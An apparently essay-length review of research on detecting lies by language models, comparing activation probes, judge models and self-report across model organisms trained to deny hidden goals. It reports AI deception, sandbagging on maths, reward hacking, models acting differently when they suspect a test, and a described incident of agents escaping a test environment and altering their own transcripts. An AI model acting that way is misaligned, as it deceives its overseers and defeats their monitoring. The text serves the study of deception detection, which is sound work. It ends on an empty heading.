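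AUROCs as low as 0.13 mean that the probe ranked most pairs backwards, probably because of how the lies are worded. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, and that checking for such a denial, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that treats "I do not know" as a sign of honesty will therefore get the ranking almost completely wrong. The benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these Llama lies. A probe built the same way at the model's middle layer ranked them well but still caught none at the 1% threshold.

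Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues checked the hazardous multiple-choice questions behind Llama's answers using a model without the usual refusal training. It disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. They are unsure how much this affects the results, because what matters is which answer Llama believed, and it could have believed an official answer that was wrong.

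### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of three families had checked only how the models behaved. Even the gender organisms, which had the best evidence of belief, did poorly on new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. One organism trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench organism trained to treat the user as a man assumed the user was a man 49% of the time.

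The base model may be part of the problem. Researchers have built many model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes confesses to things it has not been trained to do. When Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

They therefore trained seven types of new organism on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. One type assumes the user is a woman, and another assumes the user is a man. A third deliberately answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages. The other four invent citations about AI safety, avoid helping with requests that could harm animals, promote themselves over rival models, or flatter Anthropic researchers. One type did not lie consistently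 on Qwen 3.5, which left 13 organisms.

The training removes an instruction from the prompt and builds its effects into the model:

1. The researchers write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus writes about 2,000 questions, including borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear.
3. The base model answers them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 makes small edits for consistency.
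4. The researchers delete the system prompt and fine-tune the base model on the edited reasoning and answers.

Afterwards, the gender organism reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. But they had trained the organisms on such reasoning, so an organism might have learned to write it without holding the belief.

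To check for this, they tested the organisms on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a gender organism asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French should choose the adjective form that fits the gender it believes the user to have. The gender organisms made the intended assumption in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, some of which were disguised as interview puzzles. Even an organism that held the belief would not reach 100%, because the tasks made the belief relevant without requiring it.

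All the detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on these model organisms than on prompted lies told by the same base models. The table shows the medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
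| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, which could read the model organisms' reasoning when judging them, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This advantage comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers included only lies that had passed a check that the reasoning revealed the belief. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 Pro would detect lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

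If the instruction probe flagged 1% of honest answers as lies, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of actual lies. It still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often.

The instruction probe may have failed because a model trained to hold a hidden belief has no instruction to deceive in its prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when applied to inserted responses that stated no answer.

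The "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 when a prompt told the base model to keep the user's gender secret. On the trained gender organisms, its AUROC was about 0.83, a figure that Hollinsworth and colleagues read off the published chart. Fine-tuning is therefore the more likely cause of the decline, and it seems to have made this lie harder for the probe to rank, but not drastically.

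### A larger dataset and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether much more training data and more complex probes would give better results. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, balanced between falsehoods and honest statements. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. For example, an assistant might misreport the result of a tool it has just used. Whether a statement is labeled false does not depend on which model processes the text, so the same transcripts can be used to train probes for any competent model.

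About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or a no. The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply about it:

| First answer | "Yes, I answered accurately" | "No, I didn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | honest | lie |
| Deceptive | lie | honest |

To find the final lie, a probe needs a signal for the combination of the earlier lie and the word "yes", as a CCS probe does. Detecting only one of them is not enough. This may be one reason complex probes fit the dataset better. On held-out FIBS transcripts with Qwen3.5-397B, the most complex probe had an AUROC of 0.998, while linear probes at single layers averaged 0.925.

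All the probes use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest design trains a separate linear probe on the last token at each layer and averages the six scores. A second design replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Two other designs read many tokens and all six layers together.

One of these, the covariance probe, joins the six activations at each token and compresses them to a list of 64 numbers, gₜ. It measures how these numbers vary together over the n tokens it reads:

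C = (1/n) Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the average of the lists. Suppose that two of the numbers are (1, 1) at one token and (−1, −1) at the next. In another answer, they are (1, −1) and then (−1, 1). Both answers have an average of (0, 0), so a linear probe on the average cannot distinguish them. The covariance between the two numbers is 1 in the first answer and −1 in the second, so the covariance probe can. It also uses an average, computed from a separate compression.

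The axial probe is the most complex. It is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, and treats the activations as a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other. In each of its four blocks, every position first takes in information from earlier tokens at the same layer, and then from the other layers at the same token. With 100 tokens and six layers, comparing all 600 positions would take 360,000 comparisons. Comparing only positions that share a layer or a token takes at most 6 × 100² + 100 × 6² = 63,600. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this probe has 7.6 million weights, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes together.

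### The same denial from different models

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied these probes to the seven types of organism on Qwen 3.6 27B and to an eighth that they trained themselves. They asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other organisms' goals, which it honestly denied having. Before recording activations, they removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They filled in the reply once as "Yes" and once as "No" and used the difference between the probe's two scores. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both scores equally.

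In the most striking comparison, the axial probe separated one organism's lies from another organism's honest denials of the same goal with an AUROC of 0.995. An observer who saw only the transcripts could not have told the lies from the denials, so the probe was not just tracking what such an observer would conclude. But the activations came from two differently trained models. If one model's scores were generally higher for reasons unrelated to belief, that would also have helped separate the lies from the denials.

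The eighth organism is a better control because its goal depends on one line of the system prompt. If the line identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics chips towards a fictional provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. If the line identifies a free user, the model behaves normally. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier denials. The weights are identical in both cases, so a general effect of fine-tuning cannot explain the difference. The free-tier denials still tended to score higher than honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745), so the subject of the question may account for part of the score.

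The axial probe's results varied widely across the eight organisms. The last column gives the AUROC when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

| Organism | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.99 |
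| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.96 |
| User is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.88 |
| User is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.93 |
| Wrong maths answers | 0.63 | 5% | 0.93 |

The best result came from the organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves. The median AUROC across all eight organisms was 0.91, about the same as that obtained from the model's own probabilities of answering yes or no to the added question.

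The researchers suspect that the maths organism does not believe it has the hidden goal unless something in the conversation brings the goal up. A separate model that answers questions about activations also performed worst on this organism. In its reasoning, the maths organism describes what it is "trained" to do, while the gender organisms write that they "know" the user's gender.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.93 only weakly supports this explanation, though. Once the conversation contains a deliberately wrong maths answer, the transcript holds evidence against the denial, which is what FIBS trained the probe to find. The example may have activated a belief, or it may have turned the lie into a kind that is easier to detect. Treating the probe's failure as evidence that the belief was missing also brings back the circularity, because no failure could then count against the probe.

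The probes also did well at monitoring AI agents for hidden side tasks. The best had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tests and 0.980 on another, slightly higher than the strongest monitors that read the agents' visible actions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained organisms, while Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.99. Much of this difference comes from comparing different measures and selecting the best organism. The gap was still substantial when Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes directly on the seven shared types, with a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe.

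At strict thresholds, the gap nearly disappears. On the same seven types, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a 2% false positive rate, or a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The axial probe had an advantage here because its thresholds came from each organism's own honest denials, while Cooney and colleagues set theirs on ordinary requests.

The figures of 0.94 and 37% come from different versions of the test. In the direct comparison, the axial probe was applied to the denial with the text still including the organism's earlier reasoning, where it had openly stated the goal. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the median AUROC for the seven types was 0.90. The written reasoning therefore probably explains only a small part of the advantage.

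Probe architecture explains more of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS and tested them in the direct comparison, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. At the worst of these layers, training on the huge dataset gave no advantage over the "did you lie?" probe. At the best layer, the dataset and all other differences between the studies could together account for up to 0.11 of the gap, and the axial design accounts for the remaining 0.09. The 0.11 is a generous estimate because the best layer can only be identified from the test results.

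But with the follow-up question added, linear probes did almost as well as the more complex axial probe. The average of six linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90 across the eight organisms, against 0.91 for the axial probe. The question may bring the relevant information together at the last token, where a linear probe can read it. Without the question, the lie could be anywhere in the answer, so it helps to read many tokens.

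The effect of the data is harder to isolate because FIBS differs from the "did you lie?" probe's questions about cities in size, variety and subject. In tests on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that with 15,000 or more examples, spreading the same number over more families made little difference. They did not repeat this comparison on the hidden goals.

Differences between the organisms may also have contributed. Cooney and colleagues averaged over both base models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only Qwen 3.6. The Qwen 3.6 gender organisms showed the planted assumption more consistently on new tasks than the Qwen 3.5 ones did. If some Qwen 3.5 organisms did not fully hold their beliefs, every detector would have scored lower on them.

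The studies therefore agree more than their headline claims suggest. The models' activations contain information about these hidden goals that the earlier probes only partly extracted. But at a strict threshold, even the better probes missed most of the lies for most of the model organisms, and nobody has shown that a threshold chosen without labelled denials would do better.

### Beliefs that arise in ordinary training

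A planted belief gives researchers a label that they could not get from a transcript, and controls like the two versions of Bird Labs help rule out simpler explanations. If a detector fails on a model despite strong independent evidence that the model holds the planted belief, the failure is evidence against the detector. Success shows that the method can read a belief planted by this kind of training, but it is less clear whether it can read one that developed unintentionally.

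Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms probably still resemble models following a system prompt. In an example from Hollinsworth and colleagues that supports this, the reasoning of the organism that invents citations appears to quote instructions from its context about what to do if a user asks whether its citations are real, although the researchers had removed those instructions. A probe might succeed on these organisms by detecting a retained instruction to deny something, which a model that developed a hidden goal through ordinary training might not have.

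The planted goals are also short and explicit, and the organisms can write them down. Smith and colleagues warn that labels taken from written reasoning count all unspoken deception as honest, so a test based on them cannot show whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception the model has put into words. Removing the reasoning before applying the probe, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, keeps the probe from using those words but doesn't change which lies the test includes. Neither study trained organisms to evade the probes.

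Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran two tests on beliefs that came from ordinary training rather than being planted. In one, they kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then claimed that the answer key gave a different answer. When the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the new answer without the key. The axial probe's AUROC for detecting a false "yes" was close to 1 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. The model's consistent answers under neutral questioning are reasonable evidence that it held the original beliefs. But the questions have known answers, so the test does not cover beliefs that people cannot check.

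The other test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position and sometimes answer truthfully. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by judging whether they were false, not whether the model believed them. The researchers discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers because they were neither clearly deceptive nor clearly truthful. Each model's remaining truthful answers came from 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could have done well partly by recognising the subject of the question.

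With the follow-up question added, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 on the smallest model, which has 2 billion. Detection therefore improved with size on this test, as it did on ordinary facts. The hidden-goal tests don't show whether size affects detection, because every model tested in the two studies has 27 billion parameters.

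## Probes compared with asking the model, and their record on frontier models

Even if probes improve as models become more capable, they may not be worth building if simpler checks improve faster. The simplest check is to ask the model whether it lied. Another is to show the conversation to a second model and ask it whether the first one lied. Neither check requires access to activations, so people outside the company that made the model can use both. On prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues found that a judge that reads the model's reasoning improved more than any probe did as models became more capable, partly because more capable models often write down their plan to lie.

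### Asking the model whether it lied

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise their own lies. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families, in 12 settings that gave the models a reason to say something false. In one, the system prompt said that the model's developers would delete it if its chess rating rose above 1,200, and the user then asked for the winning move. The researchers asked questions neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked them again under pressure. They had GPT-5 review the answers that contradicted the belief, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

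Qwen3-235B recognised its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without extra training. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were close to chance. Larger models generally did better, though not in every comparison.

Models of all sizes also did better when asked whether the assistant in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when addressed directly. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The plain third-person prompt let the model explain its reasons and give a score from 1 to 100, while the plain first-person prompt allowed only a single letter.

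The near-perfect scores may be weak evidence of what Qwen3-235B believed. GPT-5 labelled the answers by reading the conversations alongside the correct answers, with instructions to judge the content without inferring intent. Another capable model could match many of those labels by reading carefully. In some settings, the system prompt told Qwen3-235B to lie. The result shows that a large model can recognise a false statement it has made, but not that it would admit to a lie that could not be detected from the text.

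### Training a model to report its lies

Gemma 3 had more room for improvement, so Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to say whether it had lied. They trained it on half of the kinds of lie and tested it on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and adding more varied data did not help with the kinds of lie left out of training.

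Where detectors did work on new kinds of deception, those kinds resembled the training examples on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability also detected deliberately bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in role-play.

The score of 0.98 to 0.99 comes from a model in another family, almost nine times as large, so these figures don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning on the same model. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because prompting had left little to improve.

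Hopkins and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor transfer. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, the examples in the prompt marked each correct option with a star. The model had to choose the best way to record the size, number and weight of fish. The correct answer was a chart, but the star was next to "a graph", which the model chose. When asked why, it said a graph suits quantitative measurements and did not mention the star.

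If the computation that writes the explanation receives no information about the star's effect, the model is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. Labelling that reason a lie cannot teach the model to report something it has no access to. A probe could perhaps detect the star's influence at the token where the model made its choice. But a truthfulness probe is meant to detect a belief that contradicts the model's statement, and the model may have no such belief here.

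The other explanations concern the labels. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of the question's wording, without trying to mislead. In a setting that tests whether models favour their own earlier statements, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels. A role may also change what the model believes, and the detector then learns to recognise a change of context. In all these cases, a detector could do very well on familiar lies by learning what each setting looks like.

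### A contest between text and activations

Hopkins and colleagues did not test activation probes. Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest organised by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, allowed a more direct comparison. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, led the contest for most of the month and published an account.

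One track let detectors read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The other track also let them read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI's main method used only the judge:

1. The judge sees the user's question with the suspect's final reply hidden, and answers it from its own knowledge.
2. The judge rewrites the suspect's reply as a list of plain factual claims.
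3. The judge decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, once with the options in each order.

The table gives AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' test of the suspect judging itself | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Organisers' three probes | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
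| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge nearly solved Iris but did little better than chance on Notus. Most of EleutherAI's improvement on Notus came from using the same small judge more carefully. Internal signals added about 0.02, and not all of that came from a probe. The main signal added was the suspect's probabilities of "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply had been honest. EleutherAI used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

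Most of the suspect models were poor at judging their own conversations, even though some were large. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations well when the prompt attributed them to another model, but this did not work for Gemma or Nemotron. Developers therefore cannot expect every large model to match Qwen3-235B's near-perfect score.

The scores for the teams' own methods are probably all somewhat too high. EleutherAI produced about 290 versions of its detectors, and teams could submit to the leaderboard every 30 minutes, so they had many chances to fit the validation data. On the last day, a team called SAIN Groningen used a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting to overtake EleutherAI, scoring AUROCs of about 0.97 with access to internals and 0.95 without. When EleutherAI published its account, the organisers had not announced the results on the private test data,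 which would better show whether this fine-tuning transfers to new lies.

### Probes that rank lies the wrong way round

The probes had low average scores, but their performance varied widely between models. One of the organisers' probes had an AUROC on Iris of 0.989 for Qwen and 0.479 for Nemotron. EleutherAI's own probes often did well on the development data, then fell towards chance or below it on the leaderboard.

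After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but each also had at least one unfamiliar dataset where it gave lies significantly lower deception scores than honest answers.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 would score 0.8 if someone reversed its sign. But a developer would need labelled lies from the new setting to know that the sign needed reversing. Combining probes doesn't solve this, since a probe with the wrong sign can cancel out one that works.

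EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals whose meaning changes with the context. It suggests combining many narrow probes, such as one for terse replies and one for a change of mind, with a judge model that identifies which signals matter in each conversation.

### When the judge cannot check the facts

The judge did well in the contest largely because it could check facts. The development data included claims that hydrogen has atomic number 2 and that Somalia is a type of pasta. A 9-billion-parameter model can recognise these as false without access to the suspect's activations, and can safely infer that the suspect can too.

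EleutherAI tested whether judge models could detect lies when the reply itself contained no information. It selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. It then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it did not know. This was a lie for the first 60 questions. Three judge models could still partly separate the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

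The judges seem to have done this by using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could correctly answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, any remaining separation was indistinguishable from chance. The judges also did no better than chance on denials about the suspect itself, where there was no outside fact to look up.

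This advantage should shrink as the suspect comes to know more than the judge. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions and can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC then follows from the same reasoning as for a perfect belief probe on a model with gaps in its knowledge:

AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

The judge's AUROC is 0.995 if it has the right answer to 90% of the questions, 0.875 at 50%, and 0.595 at 10%. The real decline could be steeper, because a judge can also have wrong answers. For example, a judge that treated the learning styles myth as true would flag a suspect that honestly denied it.

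A developer can use a stronger model as the judge, but a judge with as much knowledge as the model it evaluates may be just as hard to trust. The evaluated model has all the necessary knowledge to judge itself, but the result depends on its honesty. A probe needs no knowledge of its own because it reads the evaluated model's. This is the main reason to expect probes to become more valuable relative to judges, and FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) likewise argues that reading internal representations is more promising than monitoring text. But probes have to generalize to questions people can't check, because people still train them on questions with checkable answers.

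EleutherAI also doubts that lie detection can be made robust without looking inside models. It suspects that current labelling methods make it hard, perhaps impossible, to build a dataset of lies detectable only from a model's internals. If so, the tests so far mostly contain lies that a well-informed reader can spot, which favours judges.

### Claude models trained to lie

Few published results compare these methods on a frontier company's own models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used 32 model organisms to test ways of detecting lies and making models more honest, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. A summary of the study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that simple methods worked best. When asked separately to classify their own statements, the models detected their lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. General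 honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

Probes did less well. In this work, the instruction probe performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Cooney and colleagues cite as earlier evidence that probes might fail on more capable models. Their own results suggest a different cause. Probes trained the same way worked fairly well on much more capable open models when a prompt told the models to lie, but barely worked on models trained to lie. The probe may therefore have failed on Claude 3.5 Haiku because of how the researchers produced the lies, not because of the model's capability.

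Bad labels may also explain part of the probe's failure, since Cooney and colleagues found that many earlier model organisms did not clearly hold the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. But the models could classify their own lies, which suggests that the labels were not mostly noise. If the probe was tested on the same lies, bad labels are unlikely to explain all of its failure.

### Probes for reward hacking

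Researchers have also used probes to detect what a model represents about its own behavior. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) looked for reward hacking in three highly capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. For example, they copied remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently.

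Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the difference in mean activations between simple, artificial code examples to find a direction associated with reward hacking. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning misses.

Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most activated the direction, to find out what it represented. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image for its own later use. Neither resembles the code used to find the direction, so the direction evidently represents something more general than a coding style.

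In both cases, the model was only reading internet passages about someone else's cheating. The direction might also activate when an agent considers how it could cheat and decides against it. The passages therefore support the claim that the models represent cheating, but not yet the stronger claim in Goodfire's title that they know when they are cheating. Truthfulness probes have a similar problem when a model represents somebody else's belief.

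False alarms are less of a problem when detecting frequent reward hacking than when detecting rare lies. Suppose half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 75% of them with a 1% false positive rate. It raises 375 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the same rates mean that about one alarm in fourteen is correct.

### Translating activations into text

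Probes become more useful if models stop revealing their reasoning in words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge that reads a model's reasoning may therefore lose part of its advantage on frontier models.

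A probe tests for a property that researchers chose before training it. The natural language autoencoders developed at Anthropic instead describe an activation in words, so they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use copies of the target model to write the descriptions and to reconstruct activations from them. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models the researchers tested, and could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it.

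Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt, because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The model that writes the description starts as a copy of the target, so it has the target's general knowledge and could fill gaps with plausible guesses.

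Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Written descriptions also have no natural threshold, so anyone using them to detect lies has to decide which ones count as evidence of a lie, then measure missed lies and false alarms as they would for a probe.

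### Models that think they are being tested

Researchers mostly measure those errors in staged situations, and frontier models increasingly notice when a situation might be staged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

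A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examines each transcript, and a judge counts the transcript only if awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. The judge counted 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

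*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports an earlier, lower figure. In about 29% of transcripts, the internals of Claude Mythos Preview showed it privately considering that it might be in a test. The figures are not directly comparable because this one counts such thoughts whether or not they affected a choice.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one added line in one kind of task.

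A model's suspicion that it is being tested can weaken a probe's validation in two ways. The model may lie less, so researchers collect fewer lies and underestimate how often it lies elsewhere. Suspicion can also change the activations that the probe reads. Suppose a probe's score starts at 0, lying adds 2, and suspecting a test adds 3. In a staged test where the model is always suspicious, honest answers score 3 and lies score 5, so a threshold of 4 separates them. In ordinary use, without suspicion, a lie scores 2 and the probe misses it. Comparing lies with honest answers from the same staged test would not expose this problem, because suspicion raises both scores equally.

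Researchers could try to check the probe only on runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. If the model mentions this in 96% of runs, only 40 of every 1,000 would remain, and if it lied in a tenth of those, there would be 4 lies to study. The model may still have suspected a test in some of these runs without saying so. To exclude them, researchers would need a measure of suspicion based on the model's internal state, and they would have to validate that measure too.

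### What outsiders cannot measure

Most evidence on probes comes from open-weight models because anyone with enough computing power can read their activations. On closed frontier models, outside researchers can run only the checks the developer allows.

| Access to the model | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Saved transcripts | Look for contradictions and ask another model for a verdict |
| Permission to question the model | Ask neutrally for its beliefs, ask whether it lied, and use unrelated follow-up questions |
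| Activations | Train and test probes, translate activations into text, and look for unspoken awareness of a test |
| Activations and the ability to fine-tune | Plant a belief in that model and test whether a probe detects its denial |

Outsiders without access to a frontier model's activations have to rely on what its developer publishes about probes. They cannot measure how many of the model's lies a probe would catch, or how many honest answers it would flag as lies. They also cannot check whether the developer's probe tracks what the model believes or a role it is playing, or whether the model internally represents that it is being tested when it never mentions a test.

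Even invited investigators can have very limited access, as a security incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model involved. Henry also notes that the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report.

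Anyone with a model's weights can recompute its activations by running a saved transcript through it again, but the results match the original activations only if the transcript is accurate. METR found that the agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all small.

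## Experiments that would show whether extraction stays accurate

No result so far shows whether a probe on a highly capable model would identify the model's belief on a question that people get wrong. Researchers have mostly tuned detectors separately for each model, asked questions with known answers, used one or two characters at a time and planted hidden beliefs by a single method. Four experiments could each remove one of these limits, and small versions of some already exist.

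### One recipe on models of increasing capability

The 31-model comparison by Cooney and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of capability. But they searched for the best layer, classifier and settings using about 3,000 separate prompted lies and honest answers, and they set a new threshold for each model. A developer may have no labelled lies from a new model to use in such a search.

A stricter version would choose the training statements, type of classifier, relative depth of the layer and threshold on the weakest models, then apply them unchanged to 20 or more stronger ones from several families. Each model would still need its own probe weights. Raw scores are not comparable between models, so researchers could express each answer's suspicion score as the number of standard deviations above the average for that model's ordinary answers. If a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations flagged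 1% of honest answers on the weakest model but 6% on the strongest, the threshold would have failed to carry over, even if the AUROC had risen.

One test would compare a probe's accuracy on facts that every model gives correctly when asked neutrally in several wordings with its accuracy on specialist facts that only the strongest models give correctly. Because a strong model answers both sets correctly, a probe that detects what the model represents as true should be about equally accurate on both. If this held at every level of capability, it would be evidence that probes stay reliable as models improve. If the probe's accuracy on the specialist facts fell further below its accuracy on the others as models improved, the probe would probably be relying on what people generally know.

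Question difficulty could distort this comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe can seem to recognise correct answers when it only recognises hard questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.80 across all answers, but it does no better than chance at choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question.

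The experiments should also measure how much of a probe's score comes from plausibility. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested whether a probe could detect if a claim followed from given information. The probe's AUROC was 0.962, but a probe that received the claim without the information still reached 0.817. When the false claims used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.915 with the information and 0.592 without it. Plausibility helps a probe much less on items like these.

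### Claims that nobody can settle yet

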